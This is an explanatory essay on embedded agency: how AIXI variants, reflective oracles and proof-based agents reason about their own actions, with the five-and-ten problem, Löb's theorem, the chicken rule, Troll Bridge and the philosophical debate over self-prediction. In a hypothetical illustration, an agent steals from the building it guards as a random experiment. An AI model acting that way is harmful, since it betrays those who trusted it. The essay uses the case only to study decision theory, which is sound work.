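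AIXI's estimates for courses of action it doesn't take need not change. In one example, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it learns nothing that would count against the hypothesis that jumping kills. This result is sensible, but it depends entirely on the weights AIXI initially gave its hypotheses.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability has much to do with death, and know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program that stops producing output may just be a poor predictor with no further predictions to make. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The agent then considers every way of distributing it over possible futures and, in the version they study, assumes the worst one. When the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same values as before, because the agent receives no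 reward in the worst future.

In the example above, though, the smallest possible reward is 1. If the agent assumes it would keep receiving 1 in every cycle after a gap, the value of always taking action 2 rises from 2/3 to 4/3, which makes action 2 better than action 1. The best action therefore depends on how the agent interprets the missing probability.

Treating death as missing probability therefore only partly answers dxu. A program in the mixture could simulate the agent's hardware and stop producing percepts when a fire destroys it, which would give AIXI a reason to avoid fires. But the hardware in that program has no special connection to the agent, and damage that alters the agent without stopping it leaves no probability missing.

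### Models that predict the agent

Everitt and colleagues go further and let the model predict what the agent will do. In their physicalistic model, the world has a hidden state s that contains facts about the agent which the agent can't see. The model gives probabilities to whole histories, which it builds up one step at a time:

μ(s, history) = μ(s) × μ(a_1 | s) × μ(e_1 | s, a_1) × μ(a_2 | s, a_1, e_1) × …

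AIXI's mixture has no counterpart to the factors for a_1 and a_2, which are the probabilities that the agent takes each action, given its hidden state and what has happened so far. Without such factors, every action is in the same position as the decision to pet the kitten.

Once actions have probabilities, the agent has to decide whether to treat its actions as evidence, and there are more ways to do this in a series of decisions than in a single one. Everitt and colleagues find one natural way to extend causal decision theory (CDT) to a series of decisions, but two ways to extend evidential decision theory (EDT), depending on whether the agent updates on its next action or on its whole policy.

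Suppose a person can pet the kitten on each of two successive days, and her two choices are independent given whether she has the parasite. As before, infected people pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy people 20%. On the first day, she considers petting it both times. What probability of infection should she use?

| Rule | What she conditions on | P(parasite) |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Nothing | 0.5 |
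| EDT, updating on the next action | Petting today | 0.8 |
| EDT, updating on the whole policy | Petting on both days | 0.94 |

The last figure is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²).

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's policy is deterministic, so in reality all but one of the available actions have probability zero, but the model gives every one of them a nonzero probability. They accept this mismatch and require only that the model be accurate in the ways that matter to the agent.

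Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made a more drastic proposal in 2012, which they called space-time embedded intelligence. In its most extreme form, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. The world's program can overwrite these bits like any others, so the model covers destruction, damage and side effects without extra rules. The model has no input or output channels, and the history has no special place for actions.

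Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embedding, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. A decision is also hard to find in this setup, because the bits just change according to the program. A designer could compare possible starting strings and ask how the world would go with each, but the designer would be choosing from outside the world, as Alexei does.

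### Reflective oracles

Everitt and colleagues take the agent's model as given, so they don't explain how an agent could learn about a world that contains it. AIXI can't learn about such a world because it is harder to compute than any environment it considers. Making the hypotheses more powerful doesn't help by itself, since an agent that plans with them is harder to compute than they are.

Researchers at MIRI found a solution to this problem using reflective oracles. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it couldn't compute. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine T output 1 with probability greater than q?", where T may consult the same oracle.

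A reflective oracle avoids paradox because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the query. Suppose T asks the oracle whether T itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, T outputs 0, and if it always answers no, T outputs 1, so either answer is wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

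AIXI can use a reflective oracle to plan, and the environments it considers can use the oracle too, so agent and environment have the same level of computability. One reflective AIXI can then include others in its hypotheses and learn to predict them. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge to the right answer. But they consider it a serious limitation that the agent still has unlimited computing power.

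Reflective AIXI also keeps the double bar. It can consider worlds that contain agents just like it, but its own actions are still inputs to those worlds. Meulemans and colleagues therefore call it "decoupled", their word for dualistic. They say the same of Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant that predicts its own policy but keeps its beliefs about that policy separate from its beliefs about the environment.

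### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter try what they call the most obvious way to embed AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that it fails, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail before. Their "joint AIXI" uses a single universal distribution to predict the whole history, including both actions and percepts. To evaluate an action, it adds the action to the history and predicts the next percept.

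Because each hypothesis predicts actions too, the agent's own action changes the hypotheses' weights. Suppose one press remains and two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, the agent always presses 1 and the environment is echo. Under the second, the agent presses at random and the environment is flip. Pressing 1 favours the first hypothesis by two to one, so its expected reward is 2/3. Pressing 0 rules out the first hypothesis, leaving flip and a guaranteed reward of 1, so joint AIXI presses 0.

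AIXI would give echo and flip a weight of 1/2 each, whichever button it was considering, so it would be indifferent between the buttons. Joint AIXI behaves like an EDT agent, and Wyeth and Hutter identify it with the version of EDT that updates on the next action.

Joint AIXI's actions come from its own planning, which is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis describes them correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask whether it can learn in the worst case, where an adversary chooses the actions. They use the echo environment, perhaps the easiest one to learn, in which each percept matches the action just taken. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match. The probability it gives to an unbroken run of matches shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. By contrast, AIXI's own mixture keeps that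 probability above a fixed positive number for every sequence of actions, so it learns the rule.

The proof adapts an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane on predicting selected bits of a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter also draw on that source to show that joint AIXI eventually learns any deterministic environment, however the adversary chooses the actions, if it normalises its predictions by rescaling them at each step to add up to 1. They think this is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

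Together, the two theorems show that the original failure comes from missing probability. The rescaled version comes to treat a mismatch as negligible compared with a match. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the two probabilities, so the unscaled version must do the same, and only the missing probability keeps its confidence down. If missing probability means death, then joint AIXI, faced with a machine that only repeats its button presses, never becomes confident that it will survive the next press.

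Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture without this weakness. It converts each of the same joint hypotheses into an environment and weights them only by how well they predicted the percepts, so the agent's past actions don't count as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does, so it also learns the echo environment.

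Their negative result relies on sequences of actions that are not computable, and joint AIXI may never produce one. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments when it chooses its own actions.

### What Meulemans and colleagues assume

In the same year, Meulemans and colleagues replaced environments with "universes", which assign probabilities to whole histories and so describe the agent and its surroundings together. Their agent weights universes by simplicity and updates these weights on its own actions as well as its percepts, much as joint AIXI does.

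The main defect of joint AIXI is that its hypotheses do not include its own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues repair this with a reflective oracle, or with a related device of their own called a reflective universal inductor. Either one allows the universes the agent reasons about to contain the agent itself. They prove that the agent's predictions of itself and of everything else then converge to the truth.

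The set of actions is finite and fixed in advance. The framework also requires a "grain of uncertainty", which means the agent's mixture over universes must give positive probability to every possible history and every action that could follow it. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement. Every action counterfactual is then defined, but not necessarily sensible. If every other universe rules out an action, what the agent expects from that action depends only on the random universe.

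The boundary remains in their method of finding the best policy. The mixture contains a prediction of what the agent will do next. To plan, the fully optimising version of the agent replaces this prediction with the policy it is considering and leaves the predictions of percepts unchanged. (Other versions plan only a few steps ahead and use the self-prediction for everything after that.) Demski and Garrabrant described this operation for someone who views a decision problem from outside, with the agent's place left empty. Here the agent performs it on its own model, which is possible because the notation labels every symbol in the history as an action or a percept.

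Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that a dualistic agent would behave exactly like the embedded one if its only hypothesis were the environment that this procedure extracts. They argue that the two would still have different beliefs, since the dualistic agent would be certain of its environment and the embedded one would not. This difference would affect any agent that uses its uncertainty to decide what to explore.

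### What is left of the boundary

These models remove two parts of the boundary between agent and environment. The first is the rule that the agent does not predict its own actions. The second is the gap in computability between the agent and its hypotheses, which prevents those hypotheses from including the agent.

| Model | Predicts the agent's actions together with the environment? | Hypotheses can include the agent's actual behaviour? |
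|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | No |
| Physicalistic model (Everitt and colleagues) | Yes | Not addressed, as the model is given |
| Reflective AIXI | No | Yes |
| Joint AIXI (Wyeth and Hutter) | Yes | No |
| Universes (Meulemans and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |

All five use a finite set of actions, listed from the start, and a marked place in the history where one of them goes in each cycle. The agent can always perform any of these actions, because whichever one it selects enters the history. Everitt and colleagues set aside environments that alter the agent's algorithm, because they want to study planning. Meulemans and colleagues also leave out changes to the agent's policy, whether by the agent or by its environment. Wyeth and Hutter don't discuss more radical theories such as infra-Bayesian physicalism, which start from different foundations.

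Dillon could fairly point out that researchers who set out to embed AIXI nearly all kept its output channel, because it marks which part of the history the agent should vary when it compares its options. Orseau and Ring removed the channel, and their most extreme model no longer specifies what the agent is choosing between. But a model needs such a channel whether or not anything in the world corresponds to it, and dxu's objection was about the world. When a fault changes what the machine does with the agent's decisions, the symbol in the model no longer matches the event in the hardware, and none of the five models has a hypothesis that explicitly describes this mismatch.

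## What goes wrong when an agent reasons about its own choice as a fact about the world?

When a model predicts the agent's actions along with everything else, the agent may learn what it will do before it has finished deciding. The five-and-ten problem shows how much trouble this can cause for an agent that knows everything about its situation, including its own program. The agent has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant use this problem as an illustration because nothing else in it is difficult, so if an agent gets it wrong, the fault must lie in how it works out the consequences of its actions.

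### Dividing by zero

Suppose the agent follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and is certain it will take the $5. When it tries to calculate what taking the $10 would lead to, it gets 0/0, like the player who was sure she would press A. It values taking the $5 at 5 but can't assign a value to taking the $10, so its calculation gives it no reason to reconsider.

An ideal Bayesian reasoner that knows its own program knows its action from the start, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth, and what a program outputs is a matter of logic. It therefore lacks the uncertainty about its own action that would help here. Demski and Garrabrant add that agents with weaker logical powers can run into the same problem, since they may still work out what they will do.

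### How a proof can lead to the $5

An agent that reasons with proofs doesn't have to divide by anything. Demski and Garrabrant describe one as a program, A, with three instructions:

1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5, then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. On finding such a proof with x greater than y, output 5.
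3. Otherwise, output 10.

As before, the universe program, U, outputs whatever A outputs, and each program can refer to the other's code. If its proof search is long enough, A always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no proof that the $5 is better and so to take the $10.

There are two reasons for this. The first is that in formal logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So when A does not output 10, "if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0" and "if A outputs 10, then U outputs a million" are both true.

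The second is Löb's theorem, from 1955, which applies to theories that can reason about their own proofs. One might expect such a theory to accept, for any sentence P, that if P has a proof, then P is true. Löb's theorem says that the theory can prove this only for those sentences P that it can prove anyway. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that",

□(□P → P) → □P

So if the theory can show that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P.

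Now let S be the sentence "if A outputs 5, then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. A will eventually find this proof, or another in which x is greater than y, and will output 5.
3. U then outputs 5 as well, so the first half of S is true.
4. A does not output 10, so the second half of S is true too.
5. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.
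6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the code of the two programs, so A's own theory can prove the conclusion in step 5.
7. By Löb's theorem, the theory can prove S.
8. A finds a proof and takes the $5.

(Since A stops searching eventually, the argument strictly needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.)

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. A has made no logical mistake, and S is true, but only because A takes the $5, which it does because it has proved S. Searching longer doesn't help, because it only makes A more likely to find the proof.

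### Why the $5 and not the $10?

The argument seems to work equally well in reverse. Let T be the sentence "if A outputs 5, then U outputs 0, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 10". A proof of T should lead A to take the $10, which would make T true. Jozdien, a commenter on Demski and Garrabrant's 2018 post, asked why this doesn't happen. Demski replied that the asymmetry comes from A's code, which searches for proofs that the $5 is better and treats the $10 as the default.

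In another exchange there, Eigil Rischel and a commenter called Gurkenglas identify the step that fails. A takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 is better, and takes the $10 only if it finds no such proof. If A's theory were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including S, and A would take the $5 even though the theory also proved T. The theory would therefore have to prove its own consistency to show that a proof of T leads A to take the $10. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives, no consistent theory of this kind can do that.

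A designer could remove the default by making A act on whichever proof it finds first, but then A's choice can depend on the order of the search. If A looks for short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the true payoffs follow in a few lines from U's code. But if U computes the same outputs in a much more complicated way, proving the true payoffs takes longer, while the spurious proof stays about as short because it bypasses most of U's code. A may then find the spurious proof first. Demski points out that people who build theorem provers don't usually think that the search order could affect which theorems are true.

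### A little uncertainty

In a comment on the 2018 post, Dillon called the five-and-ten problem another example of how brittle logic-based systems are. He said that a real agent never has definite knowledge of its own actions because, for instance, its hardware might fail. If it gives every action some small probability, it never divides by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for the case in which it does. They add that giving each action a small probability guarantees that the agent will expect something from it, but what the agent expects may be absurd. Their example is an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits.

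When an agent reasons about its own choice as a fact about the world, its choice can depend on what it already expected to choose. Suppose the left path is worth 5, while the right path is worth 10 to a working agent but −100 to a damaged one. There is a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that sends the agent right. If the agent is sure that it would never go right while working, then going right is conclusive evidence of damage, so it values the right path at −100 and goes left, as it expected. But if it had started out thinking there was a 1% chance that it would go right while working, the probability of damage given that it goes right would be only about 1 in 10,000. The right path would then be worth about 9.99, and the agent would take it.

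Dillon asked whether he should throw away his camera because a cosmic ray had turned one pixel white. He has a fair point that a fault can be small. If the agent knew that the ray would change its direction and nothing else, going right would not be evidence that anything else was wrong, and it would value the right path at 10. But the agent would need to know a lot to be sure that whatever changes its action leaves everything else alone.

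### Trying things at random

An agent could also find out what its actions lead to by taking them. In epsilon-exploration, it takes each action at random with a small probability, epsilon, so if it plays similar games often enough, it gathers experience of every action. It must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat exploration as a separate situation and ignore what it learned there.

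An obvious problem with exploration, which Garrabrant mentions in the comments, is that some actions are irreversible, and an agent that tries everything will eventually try shutting itself off. A less obvious problem is that an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken on purpose. Dillon didn't see how, and asked why the result should depend on whether the agent really wanted to take the action.

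An agent's reasons for acting matter if somebody else responds to them. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code. Suppose the job is worth 100 and the goods in the building are worth 50. An honest guard gets 100. An agent that steals once, as a random experiment, may get 150, because the interviewer could not have foreseen the theft or doesn't think a one-off is worth punishing. The agent's records then show that stealing pays better than honesty. But if the agent plans to steal, the interviewer will see this and won't hire it, so it will get nothing.

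### Playing chicken with the universe

To keep an agent from predicting when it will explore, we can have it take a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do. The strictest version is the chicken rule, which has the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take.

In the five-and-ten problem, the chicken rule blocks the spurious proof. Suppose the agent's theory proved that if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0. The universe's code shows that if it takes the $10, it gets 10. It can't get both, so the theory would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, and the theory would have proved something false. A theory that proves only truths therefore can't contain the spurious proof. Garrabrant says that such an agent will, given enough time, prove that the $5 leads to 5 and the $10 leads to 10.

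The rule sounds paradoxical, and a commenter called Shmi objected that an agent can't act against its own algorithm. Vladimir Nesov answered that the rule is part of the algorithm and determines what the agent would do if it found a certain proof. The agent would respond by making the proof's conclusion false, so an agent with a sound theory never finds such a proof.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) similarly suggests that if any agent is free to choose, her actions can't always be predicted, even with full information about her and her situation and even if she doesn't choose at random. An agent that follows the chicken rule fits this description, since it would respond to a proof of what it was about to do by doing something else.

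Garrabrant points out that the chicken rule relies on the agent proving everything that follows from what it has already proved. A real theorem prover might prove "I take the $5, and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the $5". The longer sentence doesn't trigger the rule, but it is enough for the argument from Löb's theorem.

### The troll under the bridge

A better search also solves the five-and-ten problem. The agent can collect every proof of the form "this action leads to this payoff" and take the action with the highest provable payoff, rather than act on the first proof that favours one option. It easily proves that taking the $10 leads to a payoff of 10, and no sound proof establishes a higher one.

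This agent runs into difficulty in a problem from *Troll Bridge*, whose results are due to Sam Eisenstat. The agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the simplest version, the only dumb reason is that the agent's theory, the standard theory of arithmetic known as PA, is inconsistent. Crossing pays −10 if the bridge explodes and 10 if it doesn't. The agent can also wade through the stream, which pays 0. PA is almost certainly consistent, so the agent could simply walk across. But it can reason like this:

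1. Suppose that PA proves that crossing pays −10, and that I cross anyway.
2. I would cross only if I had also proved that crossing pays 0 or 10.
3. PA would then have proved two different payoffs for something I actually do, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing pays −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing pays −10.

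The agent wades through the stream. *Troll Bridge* accepts that this may be the right decision for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that its theory is consistent. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode seems wrong, because it is reasoning as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

In another version of the problem, an agent that uses probabilities also misjudges the risk. It follows EDT with a form of the chicken rule, so it crosses if it gives crossing probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for that reason. A similar proof convinces the agent that the bridge would explode if it crossed. Suppose that a safe crossing is worth 10, an explosion is worth −0.000001, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its logic is unsound. Crossing should be worth about 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, but the agent values it at −0.000001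 and doesn't cross. Some learning agents cross safely many times, then find the proof and never cross again.

The chicken rule stops agents from rejecting actions because of spurious proofs, but in Troll Bridge it makes another spurious proof possible. Researchers had hoped to tell genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones by the length of their proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* challenges that idea with an earlier, more abstract version of Troll Bridge, in which one action yields 5 for certain and the other yields 10, or 0 if the agent's theory is inconsistent.

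One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent was sensible not to cross if crossing required trusting a proof of its own consistency and only an inconsistent theory supplies such a proof. The reply there uses the example of a chess player considering a strange move. She must work out what the move would lead to without assuming that she has gone mad and will play the rest of the game badly. Otherwise, she may reject a good move only because it would be out of character. The same advice would have helped the agent with the cosmic ray, but following it requires separating the action from what the action would reveal about the agent, and none of the repairs so far explains how to do this.

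### A private coin

Gurkenglas proposed that the agent should always keep an infinitesimal chance, ε, of doing something else. If it proved S, it would believe that the $5 leads to 5 and the $10 leads to 0, so it would take the $5 with probability 1 − ε and the $10 with probability ε. Under S, the average payoff would be 5 − 5ε, but the actual average would be 5 + 5ε. Proving S would no longer make S true, so Löb's theorem would not apply.

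Garrabrant saw several problems with this proposal. One is that it assumes the payoff is a linear function of the agent's probabilities, which is false when somebody can predict those probabilities. Suppose the agent plays matching pennies, a game in which it wins if its coin matches its opponent's. The opponent knows the probability p that the agent will show heads, but not which side it will show, and always shows the less likely side. The agent's chance of winning is then p when p is below 1/2 and 1 − p when it is above. Extending the straight line from small values of p would lead the agent to expect that it would always win by always showing heads, when in fact it would always lose.

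Gurkenglas replied that an agent with an unpredictable coin should treat "heads with probability p" as a separate action for each p, and can then work out that 1/2 is best. Garrabrant agreed that this is the right way to think about the game. But the agent would have to know that it was in such a game, which means knowing how its opponent's choice depends on its own.

Garrabrant's main objection is to the coin itself. Suppose the agent has a supply of random bits, acts unusually only when they come out in some very rare pattern, and is promised that the bits affect nothing else in the world. It can then compare what happens when the bits make it take the $10 with what happens when they make it take the $5. Garrabrant says this amounts to giving the agent "a causal counterfactual that you constructed". The comparison is the randomised trial behind causal decision theory (CDT), carried out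 inside the agent. The agent gets the right answer because the promise has already separated its action from everything else.

To show that the separation can go wrong, Garrabrant gives the agent a twin with exactly the same program. Each twin faces its own five-and-ten problem, and a consistency checker gives both of them 0 if they choose differently. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the $10. The agent can prove two things about its payoff:

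| What the agent proves about its twin | Payoff | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| The twin does whatever the agent does | 5 + 5p | Take the $10 |
| The twin takes the $5 (by Löb's theorem) | 5 − 5p | Take the $5 |

Gurkenglas hadn't said what the agent should do when its proofs conflict, so Garrabrant assumes it takes the $5 by default. Both twins then take the $5, which completes the argument from Löb's theorem. The agent's rule is to ignore proofs about its own action, because there is always a chance it will act differently. But the damaging proof is now about the twin, which the agent counts as part of its environment, so the rule doesn't apply.

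Gurkenglas answered that the twin has random bits too, so the agent can't be certain that they will choose alike. If each twin deviates independently with infinitesimal probability ε, they match with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε², and an agent that aims for the $10 can expect to get very nearly $10. This calculation assumes that if the agent changed its plan, the twin's plan would change too, while the twin's random bits would stay independent. An agent that held the twin's plan fixed at the $5 would instead expect a very bad result from aiming for the $10. Gurkenglas's choice of what to vary and what to hold fixed is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from giving each twin an infinitesimal chance of deviating.

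### What Demski concedes

Ian Televan, another commenter on the 2018 post, listed all four pairs of payoffs (x, y) consistent with A's code. A takes the $10 if the pair is (0, 10), (5, 10) or (10, 10), and takes the $5 if it is (5, 0). He then imagined a second program with the outputs swapped, which takes the $10 when x is greater than y and the $5 otherwise. Only (5, 10) is consistent with both programs, and it gives the true payoffs.

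Demski replied that the agent doesn't need to swap anything. If it thinks only about the environment and ignores what it knows about its own code, it will see at once that taking the $10 leads to 10. So an agent that can form a boundary between itself and its environment has already solved the problem. He said the point of the exercise was to do decision theory without such a boundary.

Demski's point supports Dillon, though Demski wasn't answering him. Demski grants that a boundary is enough to solve the five-and-ten problem, and the failed repairs suggest that the problem is hard to solve without a boundary or something equivalent. Random bits work when the agent can assume they affect nothing else, and the chess player has to treat her move as if it were no evidence about her.

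But Demski doesn't say that a boundary is necessary, that every agent has one, or that it is always wise for an agent to ignore its own code. The applicant for the security job, for example, needs to remember that the interviewer can read its code.

The example also counts against Dillon. A has exactly the kind of output he asked for, and its outputs are even easier to count than the pins on a processor. It can output only 5 or 10, its code lists both, and U responds to each in a fixed way. A still takes the $5, because it uses what it knows about its output to evaluate its options. If an agent needs a boundary to decide well, that boundary must apply to its reasoning as well as to its outputs.

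Televan said when he compares two actions, he is "selectively blind" to the fact that he would never take the worse one. Demski agreed that many people share this intuition and said the problem is to formalise the right kind of blindness.

### Can someone predict a choice while making it?

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a person can assign probabilities to her own actions while she is deciding between them. If she can't, or shouldn't, then an agent that reasons from its own predicted choice breaks a rule that also applies to human deliberation.

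Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two versions of the claim. The weak thesis is that an agent choosing between options doesn't give any of them a probability of zero or one, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis would be enough to rule out the division by zero. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended the strong one.

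Their arguments start from the idea that a person's probabilities show in the bets she will accept. If she thinks rain is 60% likely, she should be willing to pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Spohn argued in 1977 that bets on one's own actions don't work like this. Suppose an evening at home is worth 10 to someone and an evening out is worth 12. She is offered a ticket for 97 that pays 100 if she stays at home. It adds 3 to the value of staying in, so she buys it and stays in. Had she instead been offered a ticket for 1 that pays 2 if she stays at home, it would have added only 1, so she would have refused it and gone out. If these decisions reflected a probability of staying in, the first would put it at 97% or more and the second at 50% or less. Her decisions depend on how much she stands to gain, whatever the odds.

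Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, bases his argument on someone who prefers option a to option b and can bet on which she will choose. She can bet on a, choose it and collect, so she should be willing to pay any price up to the full value of the prize. If her betting rate is her probability, she is certain that she will choose a. Then b is no longer a serious possibility for her and so, by the weak thesis, isn't one of her options. Since this would happen in every decision, her options would always be the same as those it is rational to choose, and a theory of rational choice would rule nothing out.

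Rabinowicz objected that being ready to buy the ticket and do *a* doesn't mean being ready to buy the ticket, because someone who doubts whether she will do *a* after buying it may well be wary of buying it. Levi replied that, in his example, buying the ticket and doing *a* is one of her options, and that options are performable, meaning that she would carry them out if she chose them. Someone who has to wait and see whether she will do *a* isn't deliberating about it.

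Levi thinks an agent's probabilities for her own options are useless for deliberation, because she can't use them to work out what those options are worth. He does not think it incoherent to have such probabilities, so his conclusion is weaker than the title of his paper suggests.

If he is right, EDT needs revision, since it divides by the probability of the action. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could have a probability for each outcome given each action without having any probability for the action itself. But the missing probability may come back. In the case of the kitten, 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people pet it, and the probability of infection is 0.8 given petting and 0.2 given not petting. If q is the probability of infection and r is the probability of petting, then

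r = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)

q = 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r)

and the only solution is r = q = 0.5. Someone who accepts all four figures has committed herself to a 50% chance of petting the kitten. To keep the gap, she would have to do without the figures that run from infection to petting, which EDT doesn't need.

### Hájek's objections

Spohn wrote that probably anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things under one's own control. Alan Hájek does not find it absurd. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), he argues that a person deciding what to do is uncertain what she will do, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. Someone choosing a drink with dinner can also judge that she is more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and much more likely to have either than a shot of petrol. If someone is choosing between two university jobs and one dean raises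 his offer by $10,000, it is natural for her to become more confident that she will take that job, even while she is still deliberating.

Hájek also thinks the gaps would behave strangely. On the strong thesis, a person can have a probability for drinking red wine this evening, lose it when she starts to think about the wine list, and regain it when she has decided. In standard Bayesian theory, probabilities change only in response to evidence, and she has received none. The gaps would also spread beyond the agent's own choices. If Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then he can't have a probability for her worrying either.

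Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that such gaps are common. A satellite navigation system, for example, has no route while it recalculates. Their main example is Agatha Christie's detective Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now pacing the garden, thinking it over. It would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident, and she hasn't yet settled on another figure. If she thinks that the butler, if guilty, would kill again, her confidence that he will kill again is suspended too.

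The comparison deals well with Hájek's complaint that gaps are strange, but Marple's gap exists only because she thinks slowly. Liu and Price believe that deliberation produces a deeper gap, which they explain with an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. Normally, when someone asks herself whether she believes something, she answers by considering whether it is true. In the same way, when she asks herself what she is going to do, she answers by considering what to do. Suppose the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether she will have toast, and then whether she expects to order toast today. The second question sounds like a request for a forecast, but the guest can answer it only by answering the first. She finds out what she will do by deciding, and while she decides, this crowds out treating herself as one more person whose behaviour she could predict from evidence.

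They also think much of the dispute is about words. If a record of what the guest expected yesterday counts as a probability, she has one while she deliberates. If a phone she carries predicts her breakfasts and counts as part of her, she can predict herself. Their companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, makes the same case about James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory (CDT) who rejects Levi's thesis. Joyce allows a deliberating agent to have beliefs about what she will do, but holds that reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy. Liu and Price take this to be Levi's point in different terms.

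In a reply to Hájek, Katia Vavova describes the thesis as the claim that, while deciding what to do, it is not rational to take into account evidence about what one is likely to do. This version seems the most useful for the five-and-ten problem. It allows A to know that it will take the $5, as long as A doesn't use that knowledge to work out what the $10 is worth.

A program can't follow this advice, however, until somebody specifies which facts count as evidence about its own choice. Garrabrant's theorem prover got around the chicken rule by adding "1 + 1 = 2" to the forbidden sentence. The twin in his example got around Gurkenglas's rule because the agent counted the twin as part of the environment. Hájek also imagines a twin who always chooses as he does, and objects that under the strong thesis he could have no probability for that twin's choice. But Garrabrant's example suggests that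 a ban on self-prediction has to cover facts like the twin's choice to keep out spurious proofs. When an agent is part of the world, many facts may be tied to its choice, including some that it needs to decide well. For example, the applicant for the security job needs to consider what the interviewer is likely to conclude about her.

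## How finely must an action be specified?

The agent's code in the five-and-ten problem lists its options, but nobody has written such a list for a person about to lift a box. Dillon thought one could be found by working inwards from the box to the motor neurons. That process does end somewhere, but it may not produce the set of actions the person should compare.

### Where working inwards stops

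Philosophers of action discuss a similar regress. Someone turns on a light by throwing a switch, and throws the switch by moving her finger. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) argues that such a chain must end in what philosophers call a basic act, one she performs directly rather than by doing something else.

Arthur Danto and Donald Davidson disagree about how many acts someone performs when she does one thing by doing another. If she types the letter "t" by moving her finger, Danto counts two acts, while Davidson counts one act with two descriptions. Pollock thinks convention can settle the question, and he adopts Danto's way of counting because one act can be more basic than another only if there are two of them.

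Basic acts don't add up to a fixed list of basic actions. Wiggling a finger is normally a basic act, but someone whose finger is paralysed might wiggle it with her other hand, and then it isn't. Pollock concludes that no type of bodily action is basic every time someone performs it. (He thinks some mental actions may be, such as recalling his mother's maiden name.)

Dillon's regress also goes further inwards than this one. Motor neurons fire when a person raises her arm, but she doesn't raise it by firing them, in the way that she turns on the light by throwing the switch. Unless special training has given her another way to fire those neurons, she can fire them on request only by raising her arm. An anatomist can trace the causes of the movement inwards to the neurons, but the action she can do directly, raising her arm, is further out.

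### Neurons, pins and patterns

How many options someone has depends on how independently she can control her motor neurons, not only on how many she has. Suppose a muscle has 100 motor neurons, each either active or silent. If she could switch each one separately, she could produce 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30. If they always became active in the same order as she pulled harder, she could produce only 101. The same neurons would give her 100 degrees of freedom in the first case and one in the second. Only experiments on what people can control would show where a real muscle lies between these extremes.

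Likewise, a processor's pins don't determine how many actions a program can choose from. Eight output pins, each at a high or low voltage, allow 256 patterns, but a program that uses them only to show a digit from 0 to 9 on a display has ten options. The number of pins also doesn't determine how long an action lasts. If a program can set all eight pins 1,000 times a second, it has 256^1000 possible sequences in one second, and doubling its speed would square that number.

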